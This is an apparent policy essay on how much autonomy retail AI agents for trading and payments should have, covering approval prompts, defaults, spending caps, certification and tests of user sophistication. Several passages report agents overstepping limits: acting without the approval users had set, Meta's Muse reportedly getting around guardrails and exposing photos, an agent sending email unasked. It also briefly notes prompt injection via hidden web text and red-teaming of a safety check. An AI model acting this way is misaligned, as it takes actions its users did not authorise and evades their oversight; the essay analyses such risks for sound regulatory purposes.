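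The prompt may leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on the files. An investment agent could make the same mistake by asking the saver to approve "40 shares at $50". A more useful prompt would show that the order puts $2,000, or 13% of the $15,000 left after the roof repair, into one company whose shares could halve.

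Some settings also prompt users less often than their names imply. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. They found that Claude's chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "needs approval". A draft does little harm, but a regulator that required such a setting would have to test what the setting actually does.

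### Approval as evidence of consent

After a loss, an agent provider could produce a log showing that the user approved every trade. The log would be good evidence that the user authorised the trades, but much weaker evidence that the user understood them. Suppose a share *p* of the actions an agent proposes are bad, and users approve bad actions at rate *b* and good ones at rate *g*. Then:

Share of approved actions that are bad = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

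Suppose *p*, the share of proposed actions that are bad, is 1%. Yan's participants who saw every action approved 40% of the excess ones and 94% of the necessary ones. At those rates, 0.4% of approved actions would be bad, so approval would cut the share of bad actions by more than half. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If they approved ordinary ones at the 97% rate of Claude Code's users, 0.9% of approved actions would be bad, almost the same share as without review. A log of 200 approvals would then be little evidence that the approved actions were good.

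American law already reflects some suspicion of consent, for example in its rules on advisers' conflicts of interest. If a provider's records show that users approve nearly everything, the provider would have trouble arguing that each approval was informed. An approval prompt also does not give users the expertise to judge an investment.

If a user approves every prompt, that record may even count against the provider. In an older disciplinary case published by FINRA, a broker couldn't recall any suggestion that his customer hadn't followed. The panel still found that his recommendations, the use of borrowed money and the frequency of trading were each unsuitable. Under the control test that FINRA later dropped, such routine agreement could help prove excessive trading.

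Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. If an agent stopped asking after 30 approved purchases, it might be relying on approvals the user gave only because they were tired of the prompts.

The same evidence suggests that a lower autonomy level isn't always more suitable. An agent that can trade options with the saver's whole $10,000 but asks before each order may be riskier than one that buys up to $1,000 of short-term bond funds a month without asking. In Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic similarly found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automated review. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect which users chose each one.

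A provider shouldn't be able to meet a suitability duty just by turning on approval prompts for every beginner. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well. They add that long reliance on automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their article is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, but it identifies a real problem with making users responsible for every decision.

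Human review can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on manipulative websites and found that human oversight improved the results because people often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they missed some actions while switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen.

### Fewer decisions, spending caps and reversible actions

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from asking users too often about small decisions. Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as individual actions, which suggests that they engage more with larger decisions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents that either checked with them at a few chosen points or waited until the end. Checking along the way cut the average time by 13.5%, and 81%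 of participants preferred it. But the experiment didn't measure protection from harm or include an agent that asked about every step.

Asking users to approve larger decisions, such as a whole plan, has its own weaknesses. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as card payments and flight bookings. Many of them trusted plans that looked plausible but were flawed. When people could edit the plans, they slightly improved one bad plan but made good ones worse. Three plans that began with a perfect score of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards.

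In one task the plan was sound, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. It got the right result in 3% to 6% of cases when it worked alone, and in 22% to 23% when people could step in while it carried out the plan. Approving the plan couldn't have prevented this error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that approving a high-level plan can't catch mistakes in low-level details.

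Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people stricter. In Yan's experiment, model review cut prompts from 18 to 10, and seven of those ten concerned excess actions, but people still approved 46% of the excess. It probably matters more that the agent asks when the user has a real choice and can understand it, such as which of three itineraries to book or whether to buy a new type of investment.

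How much a spending cap adds to prompts also depends on how often users refuse. Suppose an agent tries to send 20 payments of $200 to the wrong payee, asking for approval each time, and the user's first refusal stops it for good. A user with a 13.6% chance of refusing each payment would lose about $1,200 on average, or six payments. A user with a 60% chance would lose less than one payment on average. The first user could still lose all $4,000, but a $1,000 cap would limit either user's loss to five payments. The calculation overstates the protection prompts give, because a user who misses the wrong payee the first time may well miss it every time.

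For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel and the option to undo the action afterwards. Yan also suggests narrower rules, such as letting the agent message people it has messaged before but making it ask about anyone new. These measures suit a calendar entry or a refundable booking better than a share purchase. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that once an action is irreversible, asking the user about it only notifies them.

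Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested spending caps, so the case for them rests on arithmetic. Since caps don't improve the agent's choices, the saver's provider could combine them with a few well-chosen questions. The agent could buy up to $1,000 of short-term bond funds a month on its own, ask before buying any other type of fund, and have no access to options.

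## Who should set the default autonomy level

Someone has to set an agent's default autonomy level before a retail user starts using it. Model developers, agent providers and brokers now make that choice, sometimes all three for the same agent, and their choices differ widely.

### Defaults and limits in current products

| Product | What the agent can reach | Approval at the start | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
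| Robinhood trading | Trades only in a separate account that the customer funds | On for agents made in Robinhood's app; an outside agent may trade without asking if the customer told it to | The money in that account |
| Robinhood card | A virtual credit card | The customer decides whether to approve each purchase | A monthly limit, compulsory for customers who don't approve each purchase |
| Coinbase | A separate portfolio or the main account | Depends on the connected agent | No withdrawals; no limit on orders unless the customer sets one |
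| Public | The customer's Public accounts | The customer confirms the plan once, then no trade needs approval | The amounts in the plan; options only if the account has approval for them |
| OpenAI Dots | Connected apps and a payment wallet | The user authorises every payment | Purchases only in the United States |
| Meta Muse | Connected accounts and a one-time card number | Muse checks before it buys or sends an email | A second system reviews its internet requests |
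| Claude apps (Pro, Max and Team plans) | Connected apps | An automated check replaces most prompts | The check blocks actions it classes as risky |

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals as "turned on by default" for agents made in Robinhood's own app. According to Finder, approvals for outside agents had not yet reached every customer. The separate account limits what an outside agent can trade more than what it can see. The agent can read the positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

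Robinhood's card is stricter in one respect, because customers who choose not to approve each purchase must set a monthly limit, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. This may be because a card issuer lends its own money, whereas an agent in a funded account can lose only the customer's. Robinhood has described the card's default in two ways. Its launch announcement invited customers to opt in to approvals, while its support page describes turning them off as the customer's decision.

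Public asks customers for approval only once, when they activate a plan. After that, the company gives no advance notice of trades and doesn't wait for confirmation, and nobody can reverse a completed transaction, according to Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*. Customers get a notification after each trade and can pause an agent instantly, according to Public's *Agents*.

By December, Coinbase had added the spending limits it promised at launch, one per order and one for any 24-hour period. Both are optional, and orders have no ceiling if the customer sets neither. Coinbase also advises customers to give the agent its own portfolio, but an isolated portfolio can hold only ordinary crypto. An agent that trades American futures has to use the default portfolio, so customers can't isolate one of the riskiest products on offer. By contrast, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC,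 limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month if the owner sets no limit, according to its *Custom policies*. The owner confirms any change with a code sent by email, which protects less if the agent can read the same inbox.

Companies call many of these features "limits", but few are caps, meaning ceilings that the user can't lift. Coinbase's order limits are settings, because the customer can raise them. Its ban on withdrawals and its 5 USDC maximum for each payment an agent makes for market data are caps. Some limits exist only in the user's instructions. For example, xAI's *Use Grok Bot* recommends telling the agent to stop before purchases or legal terms. Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce a research budget that a user gives an agent this way.

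A company can also loosen its own limits on agents. In June, agents on Robinhood could place only ordinary share orders, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. The Information reports that Robinhood soon added options and planned to add crypto.

A default also needs software that enforces it. According to Techlicious, Meta says a separate system, Sentinel, approves each of Muse's internet requests. But TechCentral's *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse over internal objections, after staff had seen it get around guardrails and expose users' photos.

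### Six candidates and their incentives

To choose a good default, a company or person would need to know how often the agent errs and how much the user can afford to lose. It would also help if whoever chose the default lost money when it was wrong. None of the six obvious candidates meets all three conditions.

The model developer knows the most about the model's errors. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its automated check with invented threats, then strengthened the check until its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Few brokers and no users could run such a test. But a developer may know nothing about the saver's roof, rarely bears a trading loss, and sells more computing when agents run for longer. Developers already set part of the default for products they don't run. In Coinbase's own tests, Claude showed the user a preview and asked for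 confirmation before ordering, while ChatGPT placed the order in a single turn. Two customers with identical Coinbase settings can therefore start at different autonomy levels if they are using different models.

An agent provider can learn about both the agent and the user if it asks. The brokerage Public does not ask, and it tells customers that its tool does not consider their goals or risk tolerance. Providers benefit from higher autonomy because an agent that acts unprompted is more useful and harder to give up. Their terms also generally leave the user to bear the losses.

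Brokers and banks see every order and can refuse one on their own servers, where neither the agent nor a badly worded prompt can interfere. They also earn fees or order payments from trading, while the customer bears any losses in a funded account. It isn't yet clear how agents will affect those order payments. The Information suggests trading firms might pay less for orders from fast, well-informed agents and more for orders that are easy to anticipate.

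A regulator earns nothing from trading and can collect complaints and loss figures from every firm, but it learns slowly and knows nothing about an individual saver. Its staff get blamed for losses that make the news but not for savings that people miss because of a cautious rule, so it will probably set the default too low.

Users bear nearly all of the loss and know facts that no company has, such as when they plan to retire. A provider could make them choose an autonomy level during set-up, with nothing preselected. But users know little about the agent, and its errors may be too rare for them to have seen any.

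The agent could also set its own level by learning from past approvals. Suppose it stops asking after 30 approvals in a row, and 1% of its proposals are bad. A user who approves everything without reading is certain to approve the first 30 requests, while a user who reads every request and refuses only the bad ones has a 74% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The rule therefore gives autonomy most readily to users who aren't paying attention. A safer agent would use the record only to suggest a change, or to lower its own autonomy after a refusal.

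For business customers, the administrator is a seventh candidate. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents for organisations, which by default must get human approval before they change anything. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode their default. Retail users seldom have an administrator, although the widower's relative could act as his.

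The agent provider is best placed to set the default autonomy level because it can combine knowledge of the agent with knowledge of the user. This is true only if the provider also pays for some of the losses its mistakes cause. Brokers are better suited to enforcing caps, which requires a server that can reject orders but little knowledge of the user's plans.

### What people say they want to delegate

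How well one default can suit everyone depends on how much users differ. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
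|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | not given | 16.0% | 15.0% |

People disagreed about personal finance more than its middling average suggests. Only mental health had a larger share of people who wanted no AI involvement, and only communication and travel had larger shares who wanted AI to do everything. Some of that disagreement may be because different people saw different financial tasks.

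Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a 0.47-point increase in how much people wanted to delegate. Concern about privacy, which was as high for finance as for mental health, had no independent association with willingness to delegate. But trust is a poor guide to a safe autonomy level because advertising can raise it without making the agent more reliable.

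Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and humans keep the final say on important decisions. The open-ended answers in their survey only modestly support that conclusion. Of 2,156 usable answers about how AI should do a task, 48% asked it to act or produce the result itself, and only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The question didn't mention approval, so many people may have taken it for granted. People who wanted no AI involvement in the task were not asked this question.

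The respondents probably knew more about AI than most retail users do, since 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. They also judged imaginary agents that cost them nothing. The results are better evidence that people differ than that any particular starting level is right.

### When a forced choice beats a default

Economists have studied the same problem in pensions. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, model employees who each have an ideal saving rate. An employee loses more the further the default is from that ideal, but changing it takes effort, and people tend to put the effort off. The employer wants to minimise the total cost to its staff. Depending on the staff, the best policy is one of these:

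- **A default near the middle**, if most people need roughly the same thing.
- **A default that suits few people**, chosen to be bad enough that they quickly replace it.
- **No default and a compulsory choice**, if people's needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate.

Carroll and colleagues also studied a company that had required new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its pension. Three months after being hired, 69% of these employees were enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired after the company dropped the requirement and let people join when they liked. Having to choose evidently got many people to do something they already wanted to do.

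Compulsory choice works less well when people don't know what suits them, and Carroll and colleagues find that financial illiteracy favours a default. An invented example shows how much this matters for agents. Suppose 80% of users are novices, who lose $50 a year at a high autonomy level, and 20% are experienced users, who lose $30 a year in time and missed opportunities at a low one. Each group loses nothing at the level that suits it. If the default doesn't fit, 60% of the experienced users correct it, but only 10% of the novices do. The average cost per user is:

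Low default = 0.20 × 0.40 × $30 = $2.40

High default = 0.80 × 0.90 × $50 = $36

The low default is 15 times cheaper, partly because there are more novices and partly because the people it doesn't suit are good at changing it. If *q* is the share of novices who would choose wrongly when forced to choose, and *r* the share of experienced users who would, then:

Forced choice = 0.80 × *q* × $50 + 0.20 × *r* × $30 = $40*q* + $6*r*

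If 5% of each group choose wrongly, forced choice costs $2.30, slightly less than the low default. If 10% do, it costs $4.60. So forced choice is the cheapest option here only if almost every novice recognises that they are a novice and the decision takes negligible time.

The result would reverse for different users. Suppose the two groups are the same size, everyone loses $50 at the wrong level, and 80% of people keep a default that doesn't fit. Either default then costs an average of $20 per user (0.5 × 0.8 × $50), while a forced choice that 10% get wrong costs $5. A provider whose customers are evenly divided and well informed should make them choose, but one that advertises its app to people with no technical experience should not assume they will choose as accurately.

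The comparison assumes that a low autonomy level fully protects novices. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approval prompts prevented the same share of novices' losses, the low default would save $2.50 per user instead of $33.60.

### Defaults that firms talk people out of

A low default also has to survive the provider's marketing. If the provider persuades half of the novices to switch to the high level, the cost of the low default rises from $2.40 to:

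0.80 × 0.50 × $50 + $2.40 = $22.40

The low default is still better than the high one, and would be until the provider had persuaded 84% of the novices to choose the higher level. But it has lost more than half of its advantage, and the provider can truthfully say that all the users it persuaded chose that level.

In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), law professor Lauren Willis argued that a default set by law won't hold if firms have both a motive to oppose it and access to the customer, the decision is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. An investment agent could easily meet all these conditions. Automatic pension enrolment rarely does, since employers and fund managers mostly have no reason to talk people out of it.

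Her main example was American bank overdrafts. Many banks used to cover a card purchase that exceeded the customer's balance and then charge a fee, whether or not the customer had asked for the service. Since 2010, a Federal Reserve rule has barred overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer has opted in. The default became the cheap option, where the bank declines the purchase.

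Banks stood to lose a lot of revenue, so they campaigned to get customers to opt in to overdraft coverage, often presenting it as a protection customers were about to lose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2013 that fewer than 10% of new customers had opted in at some of the banks it studied and more than 40% at others. The legal default was the same everywhere, so the banks' own practices probably explain much of that gap. At TCF Bank, about 66% of customers had opted in by 2014. The bureau sued TCF in 2017, alleging that it had designed its sign-up process to obscure the choice and paid staff bonuses for opt-ins. TCF settled in 2018.

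The rule still helped, because most customers at most of the banks in the study kept the default and avoided the fees. But Willis found that customers who overdrew frequently, who often had the most to gain from keeping the default, were more likely to opt in. The bureau later found that most debit card overdraft fees came from purchases of $24 or less, while the typical fee was $34.

Agents could produce the same pattern if the novices most eager to trade are also the easiest to persuade. If the half who switch lose $70 a year instead of $50, the low default costs $30.40 per user instead of $22.40, and it still protects only the novices who would have lost less.

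Anthropic's one-time question to users who had set a different default is a mild form of such persuasion, and the company published safety evidence for the change. An investment app could be much more insistent, for example by offering, after every trade the user approves, to stop asking for approval. Its incentive to do this would depend on who pays for the losses. Suppose the provider earns an extra $10 a year from each user at the high level, but moving a novice there costs the novice $50. Together they are $40 worse off, but the provider still profits. If it had to refund more than 20% of such losses, it would lose money by persuading novices to switch.

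### Caps, certificates and interface rules

Willis concludes that a protective default needs substantive regulation behind it when firms want customers to leave it. A cap is the simplest kind, because persuasion can't remove it. Suppose a cap reduces a novice's loss at the high level from $50 to $20 a year and costs each experienced user $10 in blocked trades. After the provider has persuaded half of the novices, the average cost is:

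0.80 × 0.50 × $20 + $2.40 + 0.20 × $10 = $12.40

That is $10 less than without the cap. If nobody had been persuaded, the cap would have added $2 to the cost and prevented nothing, so its value depends on how many novices end up at the high level.

European payment law already combines a cap with periodic approval. A bank can let a customer make an online payment of up to €30 without an extra security check, but it must repeat the check once such payments reach €100 in total or five in a row. A regulator could write a similar rule for agents, with different amounts for reversible and irreversible actions.

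*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the source of the five-level scale, proposes certificates that fix the highest level at which an agent may operate. They would work as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never acts above a stated level.
2. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests.
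3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read.
4. The developer has to renew the certificate if the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment change.

A certificate of this kind caps a product's autonomy, but a provider could still start every user at that cap. The cap also doesn't depend on who the user is, so the accountant and the widower would have the same one. In the Coinbase tests, the same connection behaved differently with different models, so each combination of model and broker would need its own test. Three models and five brokers would make 15 combinations, and each update to a model would require retesting five of them, though the proposal allows faster renewal for minor changes.

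The suggested test also has a flaw. Testers would first run the agent on its own, then add human help until it succeeded often enough. The less help it needed, the higher its autonomy level would be. An agent that could do the task alone would get the highest level even if its product always stopped for approval before paying. The test therefore measures capability, which the paper treats as separate from autonomy. For a retail product, testers would do better to check whether the agent ever acts when it should have stopped.

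Regulators could also set rules for the interfaces people use to control agents. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (November 2025), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that a regulator might require, such as letting users edit what an agent remembers. Part of the appeal is that an interface rule also forces changes to the underlying system, because a company can't offer an edit button for memories its system can't change. A rule for autonomy might require every agent to display its current autonomy level and make lowering it as easy as raising it.

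An inspector can check an interface button more easily than an AI model. However, the Federal Reserve supplied a template consent form with its overdraft rule, and TCF Bank still signed up two-thirds of its customers for overdraft coverage. Interface rules also do little to constrain an agent that someone runs from a command line.

A regulator could instead fix the starting level, for example by requiring new retail agents to ask before every trade or purchase for the first three months. Judging by the overdraft rule, it should also limit how often a provider may invite users to change the setting, and set a cap for those who accept.

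### Objections to rules on autonomy

The first objection is paternalism. The saver is a competent adult who may buy options without an agent, or lend or spend the entire $10,000, so it seems odd for the law to decide how much help they may take from software. A default largely avoids this objection because the saver can change it. A cap needs a better justification, and the best one is that the saver can't see what they are accepting, since an agent's error rate is much harder to observe than the price of a purchase. That supports caps on losses the user is unlikely to foresee, such as repeated payments to the wrong person, more than it supports bans on risky investments that the user has understood and asked for.

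Cautious rules can also deprive people of benefits. The example assumes that novices always do worse at the high level, but someone who never gets round to moving idle cash into a savings account might do better with an agent that doesn't wait for permission. With the example's other figures unchanged, the low default's protection outweighs the inconvenience to experienced users only if novices lose more than about $3.33 a year at the high level. Regulators would have to measure missed gains as well as losses, even though users don't complain about missed gains.

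Rules on autonomy will also become outdated quickly. Britain's limit on contactless card payments rose from £10 when they began in 2007 to £100 by 2021, even though the technology changed far more slowly than AI agents are changing. If agents' errors became a tenth as costly, the novices' $50 loss would fall to $5, and a starting level that had saved $33.60 per user would save $1.20.

A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying what evidence a provider must produce, without prescribing the default level itself. New users would start at a low level unless the provider had shown, in a randomised trial with people like its customers, that those who started higher lost no more money than those who started low. The provider would have to repeat the trial after a major change to the model. Large companies could easily afford these trials, and a small one could keep the low default or rely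 on a trial of the same agent that someone else had paid for.

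## How to assess user sophistication

A trial with typical customers can show which autonomy level suits most of them, but not which individuals can handle more or need less. To find out, a provider has to assess each user's sophistication, meaning their knowledge, experience and skill, both in the subject and in supervising an agent. Financial firms have sorted investors in similar ways for decades, mostly by asking about their money and past trades.

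### Knowledge, supervision and money

A test might measure knowledge of the subject, skill in supervising an agent, or capacity for loss. A person can have any one of these without the others.

A programmer may use coding agents every day but have never bought a fund and have little money to spare. She would quickly notice if an investment agent placed the same order twice. But she might approve a fund that doubles an index's daily gains and losses without knowing how badly it can do over several years.

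A retired trader would reject that fund at once, but he has never used an agent and lives on a small pension. He may not realise that an instruction he typed in March still applies in October, or that hidden text on a web page can hijack an agent.

Someone who has just inherited $4 million could lose $10,000 without changing any plans, or perhaps even noticing, but may know nothing about investments or agents.

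Subject knowledge helps users reject bad choices, and skill at supervising an agent helps them stop errors early. Capacity for loss determines how much any remaining mistakes hurt them. The customer profile that advisers collect covers finances and investing experience but not skill at supervising software.

### What existing tests measure

The usual tests for investors predate retail agents, so they don't measure skill in supervising one.

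| Test | Knowledge of the subject | Skill in supervising an agent | Capacity for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American accredited-investor thresholds | Only if the person qualifies through a financial licence | No | Roughly, from income or net worth |
| EU opt-up to professional status | Indirectly, from trades or a job | No | Roughly, from portfolio size |
| Self-certification | The person's own word | No | The person's own word |
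| Appropriateness quiz | Yes, for one type of product | Only if it includes questions about agents | No |
| Tiered approval for options | Mostly the person's own word | No | Mostly the person's own word |

Accredited investors may buy private investments that come without the usual public disclosures. Americans qualify if they earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million, not counting their home. The SEC set these amounts in 1982 and has not raised them for inflation. SEC staff estimate that the share of households that qualify rose from 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022. This increase reflects rising prices and incomes much more than better knowledge of investing.

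In the EU, a retail client can ask for professional status, which brings wider access and fewer protections. The client must meet two of three conditions: an average of 10 significant trades a quarter over the past year, a portfolio above €500,000, and at least a year in a relevant financial job. The firm must also assess the client's expertise itself.

Counting trades made some sense as a test of sophistication when clients placed the trades themselves. An agent that trades four times a month would give its user 12 trades a quarter. If those trades were large, they would be enough to pass such a test, even if the user had only watched the agent trade.

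EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to loosen the conditions. According to CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, 30 trades in the past year or 15 significant ones over three years would meet the trading condition, the portfolio threshold would fall to €250,000, and education or training could replace work experience. An agent making four trades a month would reach 30 in eight months. The European Commission expects the rules to apply from July 2029 (*Request to ESMA for technical advice*, 2026).

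Self-certification requires the least work from firms. A British company can promote unlisted shares to someone who signs a statement that they earn at least £100,000, own at least £250,000 besides their home and pension, or have certain kinds of business experience, and the company doesn't have to check that the statement is true.

Britain's FCA wants firms to rely less on numbers when they decide whether a client qualifies as a professional. In December 2025 it proposed dropping the two-out-of-three test, partly because firms had misused it to remove protections from people who needed them, according to Macfarlanes' *Client categorisation reform*. Firms would instead assess each client's trading history, knowledge, finances and reasons for giving up protection, and they couldn't rely on the client's word alone. But the proposal would still treat wealth as a proxy for knowledge for people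 with more than £10 million to invest, who could skip this assessment if they gave informed consent.

### Robinhood's options approvals

Tiered approval for options is the existing method most like a test that agents could use, because the result determines what a customer may do. Robinhood, which began offering options in December 2017, shows how it can fail. FINRA found that the broker's written procedures made qualified supervisors responsible for approving customers, but in practice it relied on software known inside the company as "option account approval bots", with little human oversight.

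Robinhood applicants entered details such as their income, liquid net worth, employment, risk tolerance, experience and objectives, and an algorithm approved or rejected them almost instantly. According to the consent order in the Missouri Secretary of State's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC*, no staff verified these answers, and rejected applicants could reapply with different answers and be approved.

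Financial Planning's *Robinhood's lucrative options-trading platform attracts mounting scrutiny* reported that customers could unlock Robinhood's most advanced options level within minutes, while similar access could take days at Schwab or E-Trade. Robinhood also had a financial reason to approve customers, since it could earn more from handling one options contract than from handling 100 shares.

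FINRA found that Robinhood's bots often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information. A 19-year-old who claimed five years of options trading, for example, would clearly warrant a second look. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who failed its own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs.

Robinhood began monthly reviews of its options customers in April 2020. That September, Robinhood (2020) announced new financial criteria and revised experience requirements for its advanced level, as well as a tutorial for customers moving up. By May 2021 it was checking accounts weekly and downgrading those that didn't qualify.

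In June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest. This was FINRA's largest penalty up to then. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. It responded by listing improvements it had already made, including the stricter options criteria (Robinhood, 2021).

The penalty also covered system outages, unreported complaints and false information given to customers. More than $7 million of the repayments went to customers who lost money because of false information, and more than $5 million went to those harmed by outages. That left little for people whose only complaint was that Robinhood shouldn't have approved them.

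Some of the false information concerned customers' accounts. One customer who had turned off borrowing took his own life in June 2020. He left a note expressing confusion about how he could have bought securities with borrowed money. FINRA found that Robinhood had shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance. Testing customers' sophistication can't protect them from false information on their screens, and people who supervise an agent may rely on its own reports of what it has done.

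The case can guide the design of a test for users of agents, though it doesn't require one, because FINRA's approval rule covers options. Robinhood could have compared an applicant's new answers with the rejected ones. People's answers about risk are unstable, so a changed answer doesn't prove dishonesty, but a firm should ask why it changed before approving the application.

Robinhood has more than 25 million funded accounts, according to Money (2026). If it tested every account holder before letting their agents trade, wrongly approving 1% would affect more than 250,000 accounts.

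### How many people a quiz lets through

Most people who pass a quiz may be unable to supervise an agent, even if nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 people apply to let an agent act alone, and 200 of them can supervise it. If 80% of those 200 and 30% of the other 800 pass, the quiz will have passed 160 people who can supervise the agent and 240 who can't.

Able applicants who pass = 200 × 0.80 = 160

Other applicants who pass = 800 × 0.30 = 240

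Share of those passing who aren't able = 240 / 400 = 60%

The quiz recognises able applicants much better than a coin toss would, but other applicants outnumber them four to one. If everyone who fails may try once more, with the same chance of passing as before, the pass rates rise from 80% to 96% for able applicants (1 − 0.2²) and from 30% to 51% for the rest (1 − 0.7²).

Number who pass = 192 + 408 = 600

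Share of those passing who aren't able = 408 / 600 = 68%

Without a quiz, the share would be 80%. The quiz lowers it to 60%, and allowing one retake raises it to 68%. Of the 200 extra people who pass, 168 aren't able, because most of those who failed the first time weren't able either. The retake could raise the share further if people learned the answers from their first attempt. Britain's rules for high-risk investments such as crypto limit this by making people who fail twice wait at least 24 hours before trying again.

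The earlier example of default settings gives a rough idea of the cost. In that example, novices lose $50 a year at a high autonomy level and experienced users lose $30 a year at a low one. If everyone who passes the quiz on the first attempt moves to the high level, the change compared with keeping all 1,000 people at the low level is:

160 × $30 − 240 × $50 = −$7,200 a year

So the group would be better off if everyone were given a low level instead of taking the quiz. To break even, the quiz would have to pass no more than 12% of the people who aren't able, instead of 30%. If applicants had to pass two different quizzes and the results were independent, 128 able people and 72 people who aren't able would pass both, leaving the group $240 a year better off than if everyone had a low level. But the other 72 able people would be turned away.

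### Measuring what users do

How users behave may be better evidence of their sophistication than their answers to a quiz. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. If this higher rate is a sign of skill, a provider could give the agent more autonomy when it acts for users who interrupt more.

The higher rate may only reflect a different habit. Experienced users more often let Claude Code run without approval prompts, so they have to interrupt it to stop something that a new user could refuse when asked. Their turns may also contain more actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from a user rated as an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If that difference also held between experienced and new users, the interruptions per action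 would be:

New users = 5% / 5 = 1%

Experienced users = 9% / 12 = 0.75%

By this measure, experienced users would intervene less often. The calculation is only an illustration, because one study groups people by how long they have used the product and the other by apparent expertise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also questions the original figures, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

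Measuring one person's interruption rate would also take a long time. A provider would need to observe about 280 turns to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who interrupts 9% of turns from someone who interrupts 5%. At four turns a session, which is typical for Claude Code, that is 70 sessions, or almost six years for a saver who uses an agent once a month. Even then, the rate wouldn't show whether the interruptions were right, because a nervous user who stops every purchase would score higher than one who stops only the bad ones.

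Anthropic's expertise ratings come closer to measuring skill. An AI model read about 400,000 sessions and considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. For similar work, 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

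The user's occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but tells Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. The accountant is an expert at that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner. By the same reasoning, the retired trader may direct an investment agent better than the programmer.

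These ratings have limits as a test for investors. The AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who merely sounded knowledgeable might have scored well on both. Coding sessions also often end with a pass-or-fail test, but investments don't. A user who can get an agent to finish a task may still be unable to catch its mistakes.

Using chatbots is poor preparation for supervising agents, so general experience with AI is a weak measure of a user's sophistication. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. All of them had used ChatGPT. Twelve had used tools that act for a user, most of them only a few times, and none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

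In one task, students had the agent write and send an email to a professor. All 20 objected that it sent the email without checking first, and 18 wanted a preview. One admitted having told the agent to send it. An ordinary chatbot given the same instruction would only have produced a draft. In another task, the agent planned a schedule, and eight students were surprised that it had also saved a file.

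The students did distinguish sensibly between tasks. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. But the study was small, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and it had no comparison group of experienced agent users. The students were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that showed no preview, and nobody tested whether they could catch errors. Still, the agent's actions surprised them even though they probably knew more about AI than most retail users.

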